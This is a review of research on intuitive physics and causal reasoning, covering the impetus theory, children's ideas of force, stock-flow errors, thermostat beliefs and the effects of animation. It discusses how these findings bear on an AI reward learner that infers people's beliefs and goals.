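Cooke and Breedin tested this on 60 students and aerospace employees. Each person solved 12 problems, three versions each of the tube, the pendulum, a ball rolling off a cliff, and a rocket that coasts through space and then fires its engine at right angles to its path. The cliff and the rocket are the same problem in Newton's physics, because each combines steady motion in one direction with acceleration in another. They also look alike under the impetus theory, since neither object is being carried. Yet people got 72 percent of the cliff problems right and only 31 percent of the rocket problems.

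People also wrote down a reason for each answer. Cooke and Breedin counted someone as holding a naive theory if they made the same kind of error on all three versions of a problem, for at least two of the four problems. Only 3 of the 60 people met this criterion with impetus explanations. By the same rule, 11 gave consistently Newtonian explanations.

That rule is very strict. Nearly half the explanations left out something essential or merely restated the problem, so they revealed no belief. Suppose a person holds the impetus theory but gives a vague explanation half the time, at random. They have a one in eight chance of mentioning impetus on all three versions of a problem, and only about an 8 percent chance of doing so for at least two problems. Finding only 3 such people in 60 could therefore happen even if many of the 60 held the theory.

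Cooke and Breedin's more lenient rule required only four errors of the same kind among the 12 answers. The same vague believer would pass it 93 percent of the time, but only 10 of the 60 people passed with impetus explanations, and vagueness can't easily account for so low a number. Most of those who passed also gave explanations based on surface features, such as the ball following the curve of the cliff.

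About half of the impetus explanations came with a correct path, which Cooke and Breedin take as a sign that the theory has little to do with people's predictions. This is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks that a forward impetus carries the ball off the cliff while gravity pulls it down can still draw a correct curve.

In a second experiment, 148 people solved nine problems after being told to explain their answers in detail. Nobody gave impetus explanations for every version of more than one problem, whereas 30 people were consistently Newtonian. But when the same people answered seven true-or-false questions about impetus, all but three gave at least one answer that fitted the theory. Those with less physics training averaged 4.4 such answers. Guessing would produce an average of 3.5, so the fact that nearly everyone agreed with the theory at least once is only weak evidence that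 they believed it.

Cooke and Breedin conclude that people construct both their answers and their explanations as they work on a problem. In their account, people combine cues in the problem, such as the diagram and wording, with whatever seems relevant from memory, including familiar cases, fragments of theory and technical words.

In a reply, *Relative consistency and subjects' "theories" in domains such as naive physics*, Ranney (1994) agrees that the data add to the evidence that answers depend on context, but finds the conclusions poorly supported. He objects that the theory is vague, that the analysis groups too much together, that some of the problems don't distinguish between beliefs, and that the measures of ideas such as impetus are imprecise. This imprecision is easy to see in Cooke and Breedin's scoring. Their impetus category included internal pushes, curved momentum and one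 force overcoming another, and they admit that some people who wrote "momentum" may simply have meant speed.

But Ranney's own results agree with theirs, and they concern predictions, which matter more to a reward learner than explanations do. As diSessa and colleagues report, he had people draw the paths of a ball released from a pendulum and a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. Only 20 percent drew matching paths. Even when people had called the two situations fundamentally similar, only 31 percent of the drawings matched. A model estimated from such a person's drawing of the ball would usually fail to predict the path they drew for the trapeze artist.

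### Is children's idea of force coherent?

The sharpest disagreement about consistency is over what children mean by "force". In 2002, Christos Ioannides and Stella Vosniadou published a study of 105 Greek schoolchildren, from kindergarten to ninth grade. The children answered 27 questions about drawings of objects resting, falling, being thrown or being pushed. A typical question was whether there was a force on a stone, and why.

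Ioannides and Vosniadou worked out how a child would answer if they held one meaning of force throughout. For example, a child might think of force as something inside big or heavy objects, or as something objects acquire when they start to move. They then compared each child's answers with these patterns. Of the 105 children, 93 gave answers that fit one of seven meanings, and the other 12 gave mixed answers.

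The scoring allowed for a good deal of variety. Four of the original meanings were simple, but the researchers added combinations when the simple meanings failed to fit many of the children. The largest group, 24 children, attributed an internal force to objects at rest and an additional, acquired force to moving ones. Ioannides and Vosniadou call this coherent because each idea applies to its own set of situations. diSessa and colleagues reply that keeping two ideas apart doesn't make them a coherent theory. A reward learner could use either description, provided it also had information about which idea the child would use in each situation.

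diSessa and colleagues then put a similar set of questions to 30 children in English. They arranged the questions in ten sets, each with two situations and a comparison between them, and counted a set as a miss if any answer in it failed to fit a meaning. Only 5 of the 30 children matched a meaning on every set. After leaving out the preschoolers, who sometimes blamed forces on "little lobsters", and allowing two misses, the researchers could classify 10 of the remaining 21.

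They checked whether the difference came from how the study was run. Half of their questions asked about a "push or pull" instead of a "force", but this barely changed the answers. Leaving out the extra comparisons didn't explain the difference either. They also looked for meanings that the Greek study might have missed, by checking how often one child's answers matched another's. Matches were far more common than chance would produce, but so rare that the 30 children would have needed roughly 15 to 20 different meanings among them.

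Careless answers may explain more of the low score than these checks suggest. Four of the 21 older children changed their answer when they heard an identical question again, as expected if about one answer in ten were a slip. A child who held a single meaning but slipped that often would get all three answers in a set right 73 percent of the time, and would miss no more than two sets only about 46 percent of the time, close to the 10 in 21 children who did so. But at the same rate of slips, only 6 percent of children would fit a single meaning on all 27 of the Greek questions. Either the Greek children slipped much less often or their answers were scored more leniently, so neither headline figure measures coherence alone.

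diSessa and colleagues found better evidence for fragments with further questions designed to bring out particular primitives. They asked children to compare a ball whirling on a string with a ball running round inside a circular tube. Physics treats the two cases alike, but a string seems to pull the ball, while a tube seems only to guide it. Twelve of 18 children said the forces were different. Whenever they ranked the two, they gave the string the larger force, whereas random errors would have favoured the tube just as often.

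A second comparison used two blocks of different sizes, one leaning on the other. When the blocks swapped roles, 13 of 19 children changed their answers about the forces, most often by assigning the larger force to the leaning block. Eight children whom the first test had grouped together gave seven different patterns of answers. About half of the schoolchildren also said there was a force in a ringing bell, and many described this force as a vibration that spreads out and dies away. None of the seven meanings covers such a force.

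These answers show that children use the word "force" differently in different situations, but not that they would predict different motions. A child could deny that the tube exerts a force and still know where the ball will go. The reward learner needs people's predictions of motion, so the coherence dispute is less directly relevant to it than Ranney's drawings are.

### Where the false beliefs come from

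Vicovaro suggests that many errors come from generalising too far from the experience of handling objects. Someone who kicks a ball feels they are acting on something passive. The ball resists, goes where they kicked it, moves faster if they kick harder, and eventually stops. People then interpret collisions between lifeless objects in the same way, treating one object as the agent and the other as the thing acted upon. This would explain the impetus theory's fading push without assuming that anyone has worked out a theory.

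The proposal also covers errors unrelated to impetus. A steel ball presses harder on the hand than a polystyrene one. People who treat that pressure as a guide to speed will expect the steel ball to fall much faster, as many do. Air resistance does make the steel ball fall slightly faster, but people exaggerate the difference. Likewise, a ball pushes harder downhill on a steeper slope, and people tend to judge its speed by the slope at that point, although it depends on how far the ball has descended.

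If the habit is as general as Vicovaro proposes, it could provide a good starting guess about a new person's beliefs. But he also accepts that different scenes evoke different experiences. People who watch abstract shapes collide tend to neglect the force that a resting object exerts on the one that hits it. They seem to consider that force when the resting object looks like iron, perhaps because they remember bouncing off something heavy. The proposal explains the source of the errors better than it predicts which experience a person will draw on, and calibration transfer depends on that prediction.

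### One ability or several?

Recent work has moved away from choosing between one theory and a collection of fragments. *How many factors underly cognitive mechanics?* (Hartshorne, Gutierrez and Li, 2025) summarises a review by Joshua Hartshorne and Mengguo Jing of the separate literatures in education, cognitive psychology and child development. Educators find errors that survive years of teaching, while cognitive psychologists often find nearly perfect performance, even on the same physical laws. Hartshorne and Jing propose that people have several mechanisms for reasoning about motion, probably more than two, and that different tasks draw on different ones, much as vision uses many separate mechanisms to judge depth. They reject the explanations that one side is simply wrong or that confusing materials account for the gap.

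Hartshorne and colleagues gave 463 people 121 questions from five standard physics tests. People got 29 percent right, compared with 81 percent on some easier questions. The researchers found four separate patterns of variation in the answers, whereas a single ability should have led people who did well on one kind of problem to do well on the rest. Problems about objects tossed into the air were fairly strongly related to two of these patterns, but problems about balls leaving a circular path were only weakly related to any. This fits poorly with a single impetus theory, which should produce errors on both kinds of problem.

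The analysis doesn't rule out a stable false theory. It recorded only whether each answer was right, so it couldn't distinguish between people who made quite different mistakes. The method also can't distinguish several mechanisms from several parts of one mechanism. Hartshorne and colleagues add that no existing theory is precise enough to predict which questions should go together.

Another analysis suggests the fragments may be large enough to measure. *Mining and Measuring 19 Misconceptions* (2025) reports about 19 coherent misconceptions and confusions in 17,000 students' results on the Force Concept Inventory, a widely used multiple-choice test. One is the belief that impetus can act along a circular path. The method estimates how strongly each student holds each misconception, which would give a reward learner a short list of beliefs to test for, instead of one theory or thousands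 of primitives. The learner would still have to find out whether someone who chooses the curved path on a test also aims a real puck as if it will curve.

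## Do wording and familiar content change the model people apply?

Researchers can test whether a belief carries over by giving people two problems with the same physics but different content. The curved tube suits this test because water leaving a coiled hose travels straight on, just as a ball does, but most people have watched water leave a hose and few have watched a ball roll out of a coiled tube.

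### The ball and the hose

In *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) showed 80 students a clear plastic tube that lay on a table and curved through one and a half turns. The students drew the paths that a rolling ball bearing and a stream of water would take after leaving the tube, and half of them drew the ball's path first. A path counted as correct if it left in the right direction and curved by no more than 10 degrees. Of the 80 students, 53 (66 percent) drew a correct path for the water, but only 31 (39 percent) did so for the ball.

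Their counts show that 34 of the 80 students were right about one problem and wrong about the other. A rough test of whether both answers come from one belief is to predict that students who got the water right will also get the ball right, and that everyone else will get it wrong. This prediction is correct for 46 students. Predicting that everyone will get the ball wrong does slightly better, with 49, so assuming a single belief works no better than ignoring the water drawings. The drawings do provide some information about the ball answers, since 47 percent of those who got the water right also got the ball right, compared with 22 percent of the others.

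Solving the water problem first didn't clearly help students solve the ball problem. Among students who solved the water problem, 15 of the 26 who did it first also solved the ball problem, compared with 10 of the 27 who started with the ball. Kaiser and colleagues report no evidence of transfer, but with so few students, the true benefit could be from slightly below zero to more than 40 percentage points.

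They then repeated the experiment with 81 women and added a second familiar problem, about a bullet leaving a rifle with a curved barrel. Nobody had fired such a rifle, but many people in a pilot study insisted that they had seen one in cartoons or films and that the bullet would have to go straight. Of the 81 women, 51 got both familiar problems right and 39 got the ball problem right. Among those 51, 11 of the 21 who had solved the familiar problems first got the ball problem right, compared with 17 of the 30 who had started with the ball. Across both experiments, the figures were 55 percent for those who solved the familiar problems first and 47 percent for those who started with the ball, so a large benefit from solving familiar problems first is unlikely, though a modest one is still possible.

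Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people first search their memory for a similar event, and fall back on general ideas about motion, which often resemble the impetus theory, only if they find none. This would explain why the hose problem doesn't help people with the ball problem. Someone who remembers what hoses do doesn't have to think about why. Kaiser and colleagues compare this with a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. People do much better when the rule is about stamps on sealed envelopes, but only if they are old enough to remember a real postal rule like it.

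People may instead apply one false law to all three problems. One student, who had earned As in two years of high-school physics, drew the bullet and the water going straight and the ball curling round the tube. She added that a fast ball would go straighter than a slow one. If she believes that slow objects pick up more of the tube's curve, a single internal model explains all her answers, and an observer who learned how speed enters into it could use it to predict her answers from one problem to another. Kaiser and colleagues find this unlikely, because it would be a lucky coincidence that the false law gives the right answer on the familiar problems. But bullets are fast, and water from a hose often is too, so the coincidence may not be so unlikely. Comparing a fast ball with a slow trickle of water would help to test this explanation.

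Their evidence from physics training also supports their explanation less clearly than they suggest. They report that training was associated with correct answers to the ball problem but not to the familiar problems, which would make sense if only the ball problem draws on general ideas. In the second experiment, however, 32 of the 43 women with physics training got both familiar problems right, compared with 19 of the 38 without it. That gap is wider than the one for the ball problem, which 24 of the 43 and 15 of the 38 got right.

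Okubo (2000), in *Effects of Visualization on Familiar Motion Problems*, found that reminding people of hoses made them less accurate at predicting the path of water from a spiral tube, the opposite of what we would expect if memories of hoses produced the right answer. Eighty-four women without college physics, in three groups of 28, chose among nine printed paths. With no further instruction, 64 percent chose the correct, straight path. Among those reminded of using a garden hose, only 36 percent did, and half chose a path that kept curving. In the third group, who pictured the water spouting from a hose, 68 percent were right.

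Okubo concludes that picturing the experience helps and recalling it doesn't. But the group with no extra instruction did as well as the group that pictured the hose, with a difference of at most one person, so the question is why the reminder did harm. It may have brought the wrong memory to mind, such as a coiled hose. Kaiser and colleagues noticed something similar when people justified predicting a curved stream of water by mentioning whirlpools. Okubo had no group that predicted the path of a ball, so the study doesn't repeat the original comparison. Still, the reminder changed the success rate by 28 points, about as much as replacing the ball with water had changed it in the original study.

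### Levers and hydraulic lifts

The lever and the hydraulic lift share their arithmetic. A lever balances when the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ hang at distances $D_1$ and $D_2$ from the pivot such that $D_1 W_1 = D_2 W_2$. Two connected cylinders of water stay level when the weights on their lids are in proportion to the lids' areas, $W_1/A_1 = W_2/A_2$. Solving for the missing quantity gives

$$D_1 = D_2\,\frac{W_2}{W_1}, \qquad A_2 = A_1\,\frac{W_2}{W_1}$$

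In both cases, a person has to multiply a size they can see by the ratio of two weights.

Masin, Crivellaro and Varotto (2014), in *The intuitive physics of the equilibrium of the lever*, had eight students lift pairs of bottles and then mark where one should hang on a long beam to balance the other. All eight students' answers followed the pattern that the lever law requires, but they generally placed the bottle too far out. Ten other students lifted pairs of weights and adjusted the width of a cylinder on a screen. Only four followed the hydraulic law. Three followed other rules, all different, such as adding where they should have divided, and three showed no clear pattern.

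Masin and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, since people have played on seesaws but have rarely used a hydraulic lift. That is plausible, but their two experiments also differed in the people, the equipment and the kind of answer, and judging an area is probably harder than judging a distance. The results show more clearly that averages can hide the rules individuals follow. The group's average answers about the cylinders showed no structure, although seven of the ten students were following a definite rule. If a reward learner fitted one model to the group, that model would describe none of the students.

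People sometimes apply a familiar law to unfamiliar content. Masin, in *The weight of light*, drew a lever with a grey rectangle on each side and asked people to move one rectangle until the "weight" of its light balanced that of the other. Most people's answers followed the lever law, although light has no weight in this sense. The drawing of a lever presumably prompted them to use that law, whereas nothing in Kaiser and colleagues' ball problem prompted people to think of a hose.

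### Which question are people answering?

A change of wording can also alter the question people think they are answering without changing their beliefs. The best-developed example is about water in a tilted container. The surface stays level, but about 40 percent of adults answer as though it tilts. McAfee and Proffitt (1991), in *Understanding the surface orientation of liquids*, argue that these people know that water stays level, but think they are being asked how the surface should lie relative to the container, when the experimenter is asking how it lies relative to the ground.

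McAfee and Proffitt tested this by changing how they presented the problem. When they encouraged people to think about the container, most answered wrongly. When they led people to think about the surroundings, even those who had failed the usual drawing test answered accurately. The wrong drawings leaned in the same direction as the container, so they were not simply careless. McAfee and Proffitt attribute this lean to a visual effect that everyone experiences, in which a tilted frame changes how tilted a line inside it looks.

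Hecht and Proffitt (1995) say that people make much the same errors whether they draw the surface or judge one they can see, so the errors don't depend on how an experimenter communicates the task. The misreading explanation could still be right, because every version shows a tilted container, which could prompt the same misreading each time. It is harder to rule out that the helpful presentation reminded people of a fact they knew but weren't using. If so, it changed the model they applied, not just the question they answered.

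Misreading is a particular problem for calibration transfer, which starts by assuming that the observer knows the person's goal. Suppose a round glass is 8 centimetres wide, with water 2 centimetres below the rim. Level water reaches the rim when the glass tilts by about 27 degrees. From a person's drawings, an observer concludes that they think the surface leans a third as far as the glass does. Someone who believed that would expect the glass to spill at 40 degrees, when the surface would lean by 13 degrees, 27 less than the glass. The observer then sees the person tilt a real glass to 25 degrees and stop, and infers that they care a lot about staying well clear of a spill. But the person knows where the water will be and has stopped just short of spilling it.

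This explanation doesn't extend easily to the curved tube. The students in Kaiser and colleagues' study justified their different answers by citing speed or differences between liquids and solids. They didn't say they were answering different questions. Misreading also didn't account for the cannonball errors that Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found, which persisted across three wordings.

### Shops, bathtubs and blood

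The same issues arise in causal systems that have little to do with moving objects. Many of them contain a *stock*, an amount that builds up or runs down, and *flows* that add to it or take from it. If $I(t)$ is the inflow and $O(t)$ the outflow, the stock at time $T$ is

$$S(T) = S(0) + \int_0^T \big[\,I(t) - O(t)\,\big]\,dt$$

The stock therefore grows as long as the inflow exceeds the outflow, even if the inflow is falling. For example, a bathtub keeps filling while someone slowly closes the tap, until the water drains as fast as it comes in.

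Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a shop in each of 30 minutes. All had taken calculus. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96 percent) and left (95 percent), but only 44 percent could say when the shop was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest. The shop was fullest at minute 13, because more people entered than left until then. The most common wrong answer, which 29 percent gave, was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most.

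This shortcut, which Cronin and colleagues call the *correlation heuristic*, is to expect the stock to follow the same pattern as the flows. Of 282 students in a later year who drew the number of people in the shop over time, 46 percent got it wrong, and 71 percent of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net inflow.

To test whether a familiar story would help, Cronin and colleagues gave 47 undergraduates the same graph, described as being about people in a shop, water in a bathtub, or the speeds of two cars. In the car version, the stock is the distance between the cars. Twenty-two percent of the shop group correctly identified when the stock was largest, compared with 23 percent of the tub group and 38 percent of the car group. The differences were not statistically reliable, and they concluded that familiar contexts don't improve performance. But each group had only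 13 to 18 people, so the study can't rule out a large benefit. When the tub and car groups are pooled and compared with the shop group, the result is consistent with a benefit of more than 30 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between the ball and the water.

Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, ran a stronger test with 180 medical students and 180 undergraduates without medical training. Each person saw the same graph with one of six stories. The table shows the percentage who correctly said when the stock was highest.

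| Story | Medical students | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| People in a shop | 69 | 27 |
| Body weight, from energy eaten and used | 47 | 30 |
| Body fluids, from a drip and urination | 33 | 3 |
| Bone tissue, from cells that build and remove it | 14 | 13 |
| Body temperature, from warming up and cooling down | 7 | 3 |
| Blood glucose, from two hormones | 6 | 0 |

Brunstein and colleagues concluded that medical experience isn't a strong indicator of success on medical problems. The medical students did best on the shop story, and time spent in medical school made no difference. The comparison between the groups is a little uncertain, because the medical students answered online and the undergraduates on paper. Brunstein and colleagues didn't test whether success differed between the stories, but a standard test on their counts shows that chance would produce so wide a spread less than once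 in a thousand times in either group. The story therefore seems to matter a good deal, despite the earlier null result.

It is less clear that the story changed people's ideas about accumulation. Hormones are not flows of glucose, and a body resists changes in its temperature. Someone who knows this might reasonably doubt that they can add up the two lines on the graph as they would for a shop. If so, the story changed which system they thought they were reasoning about, and it would be wrong to treat their answers as mistakes about accumulation.

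Cronin and colleagues give two more reasons to think that many people lack the idea of accumulation. Letting students leave early if they answered correctly didn't improve their first attempts. When 37 undergraduates had to write down how many people were in a shop after each minute, with the shop empty at the start and 10 people entering and 5 leaving every minute, 18 got it wrong. Most of these wrote 5 each time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. None of the 18 could then use a slightly harder graph to say when a shop was fullest.

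The other 19 students are a bigger problem for the belief-sharing assumption. They had just kept a correct running total, yet only 10 of them found the fullest moment on the next graph. An observer who judged them by the warm-up would have concluded that all 19 understood accumulation, and would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

Groups with similar overall scores can also use different rules. Cronin and colleagues showed another group a shorter version of the shop problem as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or text. Success rates at identifying when the shop was fullest didn't differ reliably between formats. But among people who answered incorrectly, 44 percent of those shown the line graph chose the moment when arrivals most exceeded departures, compared with 3 percent of those shown the table.

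### Two theories of the thermostat

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. The heating runs at the same rate whatever the setting, so turning the dial far up doesn't warm a cold room any faster. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, calls this the feedback theory. He found that many people instead hold a valve theory, in which the dial controls how much heat comes out, like a tap or a car's accelerator.

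The difference matters for reward inference because the dial setting seems to show directly what someone wants. Suppose a person comes home to a room at 15°C and sets the dial to 28. An observer who assumes the feedback theory infers that they want the room at 28. But if the person holds the valve theory, they may want it at 20 and be trying to get there sooner. Kempton adds that someone who knows how thermostats work could also have a good reason to turn the dial up. Walls and furniture stay cold after the air has warmed, so a person feels comfortable sooner if the air briefly gets hotter than usual.

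Kempton's evidence that people hold the valve theory comes mainly from interviews. Of the 12 people he questioned closely in Michigan, 2 described the full valve theory and at least 3 more described part of it. He also cites a study of 38 Welsh homes, in which 62 percent of residents said turning the thermostat fully up would warm a cold house faster. From these and other limited data, he estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

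The link between theory and behaviour is weaker. Kempton had records of thermostat settings from 26 houses in New Jersey. In one, the setting changed only at natural points in the day, such as mealtimes, as the feedback theory would suggest. In another, someone changed it nearly every waking hour, as if adjusting a valve. But he never interviewed these households, and he admits that the second family might just have been quarrelling about the temperature.

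One of his interviewees, Bill, compared the thermostat to an accelerator and believed that a high setting would heat the house faster. Yet he sometimes left it at the temperature he eventually wanted, because turning it up felt sinful. An observer who saw only the dial would conclude that he held the feedback theory, and would miss both his false belief and his moral reason for not acting on it.

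Bill's model also shifted during the interview. When Kempton's questions led him to think about his parents' heating, which switched itself on and off at night, he worked out a partial feedback theory. He treated that house as a special case. Seven months later, he said he had forgotten the idea and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before. Kempton suspects that most people hold some combination of the two theories.

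He also cites unpublished data from Dedre Gentner and Yevette Tenney, who asked 43 students how they would heat a cold house quickly. The share who would set the dial above the temperature they wanted ranged from 24 to 46 percent, depending on which similar situations earlier questions had described. That fits the idea that people hold both theories and use whichever one comes to mind. But with only 43 students, the answers of about five people could account for the difference.

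### Familiar names for unfamiliar systems

Familiar content can also make people worse at learning how a system works. Beckmann and Goode (2013), in *The benefit of being naïve and knowing it*, gave 80 psychology students a simulated system with three inputs and three outputs. The equations were the same for everyone, but the variable names differed. In one version, light, water and temperature affected cherries, leaves and beetles. In another, controls A, B and C affected displays X, Y and Z. Two more versions used familiar names for only the inputs or only the outputs, and neutral names for the rest.

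The students first recorded their assumptions about the 12 possible links, of which 6 existed. They then explored the system for 21 trials and finally tried to steer the outputs to set targets. The cherry-tree group started with an average of 5.8 assumptions, compared with 2.1 for the group given neutral names. After exploring, the cherry-tree group scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no knowledge) to 1 (perfect knowledge), which was no better than guessing, while the neutral group scored 0.33. The neutral group also steered better, with an average error of 31, compared with 40 for the cherry-tree group and 53 for random moves.

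People's first assumptions about the cherry tree were right about as often as they were wrong, so the task wasn't designed to mislead them. Beckmann and Goode think the problem is that people don't test what they already assume. Those who began with six or more assumptions varied the inputs less systematically and learned less. However, people weren't assigned to hold many or few assumptions, so this link may arise because people who explore carelessly are also quick to assume things.

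Beckmann and Goode also considered whether familiar output names lead people to pursue a goal, such as growing more cherries, when they should be exploring. They found little support for this, but people given familiar output names learned somewhat less, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.066$). If some of them were trying to grow more cherries, an observer who assumed they were only exploring would be wrong about their goal as well as their beliefs.

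Familiar names can also help. Beckmann and Goode describe a 2009 study by Ard Lazonder and colleagues in which the names hinted at the true links. People who saw those names began 6 points ahead on a 12-point scale of knowledge, then gained 3.6 points, while people who saw abstract names gained 9.1. Beckmann and Goode count the smaller gain as evidence that familiarity hinders learning, but people who start halfway up a scale have less left to gain. The hose helped for much the same reason as these names did, since what people already knew happened to be true.

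When the system's parts had neutral names, people who drew a more accurate diagram of the links also controlled the system more accurately (a correlation of 0.52). In the other three versions, the correlation was between 0.14 and 0.17. Each version had only about 20 people, and those with the cherry tree differed little in how much they knew, so the gap could be chance. If it is real, asking people how a system works helps a reward learner predict how they will control it mainly when the names of its parts mean nothing to them.

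## Do motion, realism and imagined action change people's predictions?

If the famous errors come mainly from abstract diagrams, as some supporters of the noisy Newton account suggest, they should shrink or disappear when a task is more like everyday life. They would then matter less for reward inference, because it usually relies on observations of people acting in real settings.

### Watching the motion

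Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, tested this with the curved-tube problem. People were asked to choose the ball's correct path from several alternatives, shown either as still pictures or with the ball moving. Adults chose the correct, straight path more often when the ball moved. With still pictures, women chose a curved path more often than any other, and some men preferred a path that fitted the impetus theory. With motion, no men preferred an impetus path, though some women still chose a curved one. Differences in physics teaching didn't explain the gap between men and women. Kaiser and Proffitt (1987), in *Human-Display Interactions*, add that people who had predicted a curved path recognised the straight one as correct when they saw it in motion.

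Misjudging the ball's speed can't explain people's errors with still pictures. Under Newton's laws, the ball leaves the tube in a straight line at any speed, so someone applying those laws would reject a curved path even if they misjudged the speed. People must have either used a different rule for the still pictures or judged the moving ones by whether the motion looked natural. A ball that curves with nothing to turn it may look unnatural because it seems to steer itself.

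The pendulum problem is different because a wrong quantity, the ball's speed, could explain the error. If the cord is cut at the top of the swing, the ball is momentarily at rest and drops straight down. Proffitt and Kaiser (1991) report in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays* that most people who get this wrong on paper predict a parabola, the path of a ball already moving sideways. When people watch animations, they pick the straight drop and find the parabola odd. They may have known how a stationary object falls but not realised from the diagram that the ball was stationary.

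However, the benefit of motion may not last until the next question. Researchers on UC San Diego's *Animation Project* repeated the pendulum experiment, asking people to rank five outcomes by how natural they seemed. People who saw the diagram first tended to answer wrongly, then correctly once they saw the animations. People who saw the animations first tended to answer correctly, then wrongly when they saw the diagram immediately afterwards. The researchers report only these tendencies, so it is unclear how many people switched. If the animation had only supplied a missing speed, people could have used that speed again when they saw the diagram. Someone who used people's answers to the animations to predict their answers to the diagram would have misjudged them.

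Animation also helped with a puzzle about a toy boat floating in a fish tank with a heavy bolt on board. If someone moves the bolt from the boat into the water, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? In the boat, the bolt displaces its own weight of water, and in the water it displaces only its own volume:

$$V_{\text{boat}} = \frac{m}{\rho_{\text{water}}}, \qquad V_{\text{tank}} = \frac{m}{\rho_{\text{bolt}}}$$

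A 78-gram steel bolt displaces 78 cubic centimetres of water while it sits in a floating boat but only about 10 once it lies at the bottom of the tank, so moving it from the boat to the bottom makes the water level fall. Most people said the level would stay the same. Proffitt and Kaiser's team then built a tank whose level an experimenter could secretly raise or lower. People who watched the level return to its old mark thought it looked contrived, and many laughed, whereas the natural fall looked right to them.

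People in the demonstration saw how the event ended and only had to judge whether it looked right, so these successes don't show that they would have predicted the outcome correctly. Someone who would recognize the rising water as wrong on seeing it might still have expected it when planning an action. In the choice rule, $\hat T$ represents the prediction a person makes when choosing an action, before seeing its result.

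### When animation doesn't help

People did much worse with an animated satellite that opened or closed its solar panels as it spun. With no outside force, the satellite's angular momentum stays constant:

$$I_1\omega_1 = I_2\omega_2$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of spin and $I$, the moment of inertia, grows as mass moves away from the axis. If opening the panels doubles $I$, a satellite spinning ten times a minute slows to five. As Proffitt and Kaiser report, viewers thought an outside force must be at work only when the satellite stopped dead or reversed. They found it equally natural for it to slow by the right amount, slow by the wrong amount, keep its speed or even spin faster. They made similar judgments when the panels closed.

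*Influence of animation on dynamical judgments* (Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues, 1992) concludes that animation produces accurate intuitions only when a single dimension of information matters to the motion. The idea comes from *Understanding natural dynamics* (Proffitt and Gilden, 1989), which argues that people can use only one salient dimension at a time. For example, a person needs only the position of a top's centre of mass to predict how it will fall when dropped, but also needs its spin, shape and tilt to predict what it will do when spinning on a pedestal.

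The bolt seems to be an exception, because both its weight and its volume matter. Proffitt and Kaiser reply that the demonstration separates the two in time. People see the boat rise as the heavy bolt leaves it, and then see how small the bolt is as it enters the water. In contrast, people have to consider the satellite's changing shape and spin together. On this account, animation improves people's answers by breaking a problem into steps they can already handle, so it wouldn't teach them a physical law they don't know.

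Motion can also leave people unsure what they are looking at. Kaiser and Proffitt describe a display of two dots that move together and apart. Viewers can see two pendulums swinging out of step, two objects that collide and bounce back, or two that circle each other in depth. Someone who didn't know which of these a viewer saw could wrongly conclude that viewers who saw different events held different beliefs about physics.

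### Realistic pictures

A still picture can also change how people reach an answer. Schwartz (1995), in *Reasoning about the referent of a picture versus reasoning about the picture*, showed people an open hinge with a mark on each of its two boards and asked whether the marks would meet when it closed. The marks meet only if they are equally far from the pivot. Half saw a realistic perspective drawing with a taut rope holding up the upper board, and the others saw a bare line diagram.

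Schwartz used response times to infer how people were solving the task. Someone who imagines the upper board swinging down should take longer when the hinge is open wider. Someone who compares the lengths on the page should be faster on wide-open hinges whose marks would not meet, because Schwartz made the mismatches larger on those hinges.

Both patterns appeared in a first experiment with 32 students and a second with 48 adults. In the second, when the marks didn't meet, the average response time rose by about 0.08 seconds for each extra 10 degrees of opening with the realistic drawing and fell by about 0.13 seconds with the diagram. When the marks did meet, both groups took longer to answer as the angle grew, and the size of the increase suggests they imagined the board turning at about 48 degrees per second. But the diagram group started about half a second later, perhaps because they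 first compared lengths and found no clear mismatch.

The realistic drawing made little difference to accuracy. In the first experiment, people were right 74.5 percent of the time with the drawing and 69.4 percent with the diagram; in the second, 70 and 71 percent. But the two groups made different errors. Schwartz used two kinds of mismatch, depending on which way the upper mark was displaced. In the second experiment, people who saw the drawing got 82 percent of one kind right and 53 percent of the other, while people who saw the diagram got 68 and 75 percent. A reward learner that fitted a single error rate to everyone would predict the right number of mistakes, but often on the wrong problems.

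People's strategies varied more than the averages suggest. The angle explained only about 6 to 16 percent of the variation in each person's response times, and people in the first experiment described many methods, including tilting their heads and looking for isosceles triangles. Still, the results suggest that the drawing affected whether people imagined the board turning or compared its parts, and did not change the laws they believed or the quantities they had. Both groups could know that a hinge turns about its pivot and could see where the marks were. Which method people used may depend on how much work each one takes.

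### Imagining an action or a fall

Daniel Schwartz and John Black studied imagined action in 1999 with a problem about pouring. Suppose a wide glass and a narrow one hold water to the same height, and someone tilts them both. Which spills first? If the water starts a distance $h$ below the rim of a glass of radius $r$, and is deep enough to keep the bottom covered, it reaches the rim at an angle $\theta$ given by

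$$\tan\theta = \frac{h}{r}$$

When tilted, a glass 8 centimetres wide with water 2 centimetres below the rim spills at 27 degrees, and one 4 centimetres wide with water at the same level spills at 45. People often get this wrong when they reason about it in the abstract. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reports that they were more accurate when they imagined tilting the glass themselves, so their abstract answers would have been a poor guide to how they pour.

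Vicovaro describes a similar result that he and Corneli obtained in 2007. People's predictions about friction were wrong when they reasoned abstractly but correct when they imagined pushing an object along a surface.

Imagined motion seems to help with timing as well. Huber and Krist (2004), in *When Is the Ball Going to Hit the Ground?*, showed people an animated ball that rolled off a horizontal surface and fell out of sight. People who had to indicate the moment of landing did better than people who rated how long the fall would take on a scale. The ratings also depended on the ball's sideways speed, although only the height affects the fall time if air resistance is ignored.

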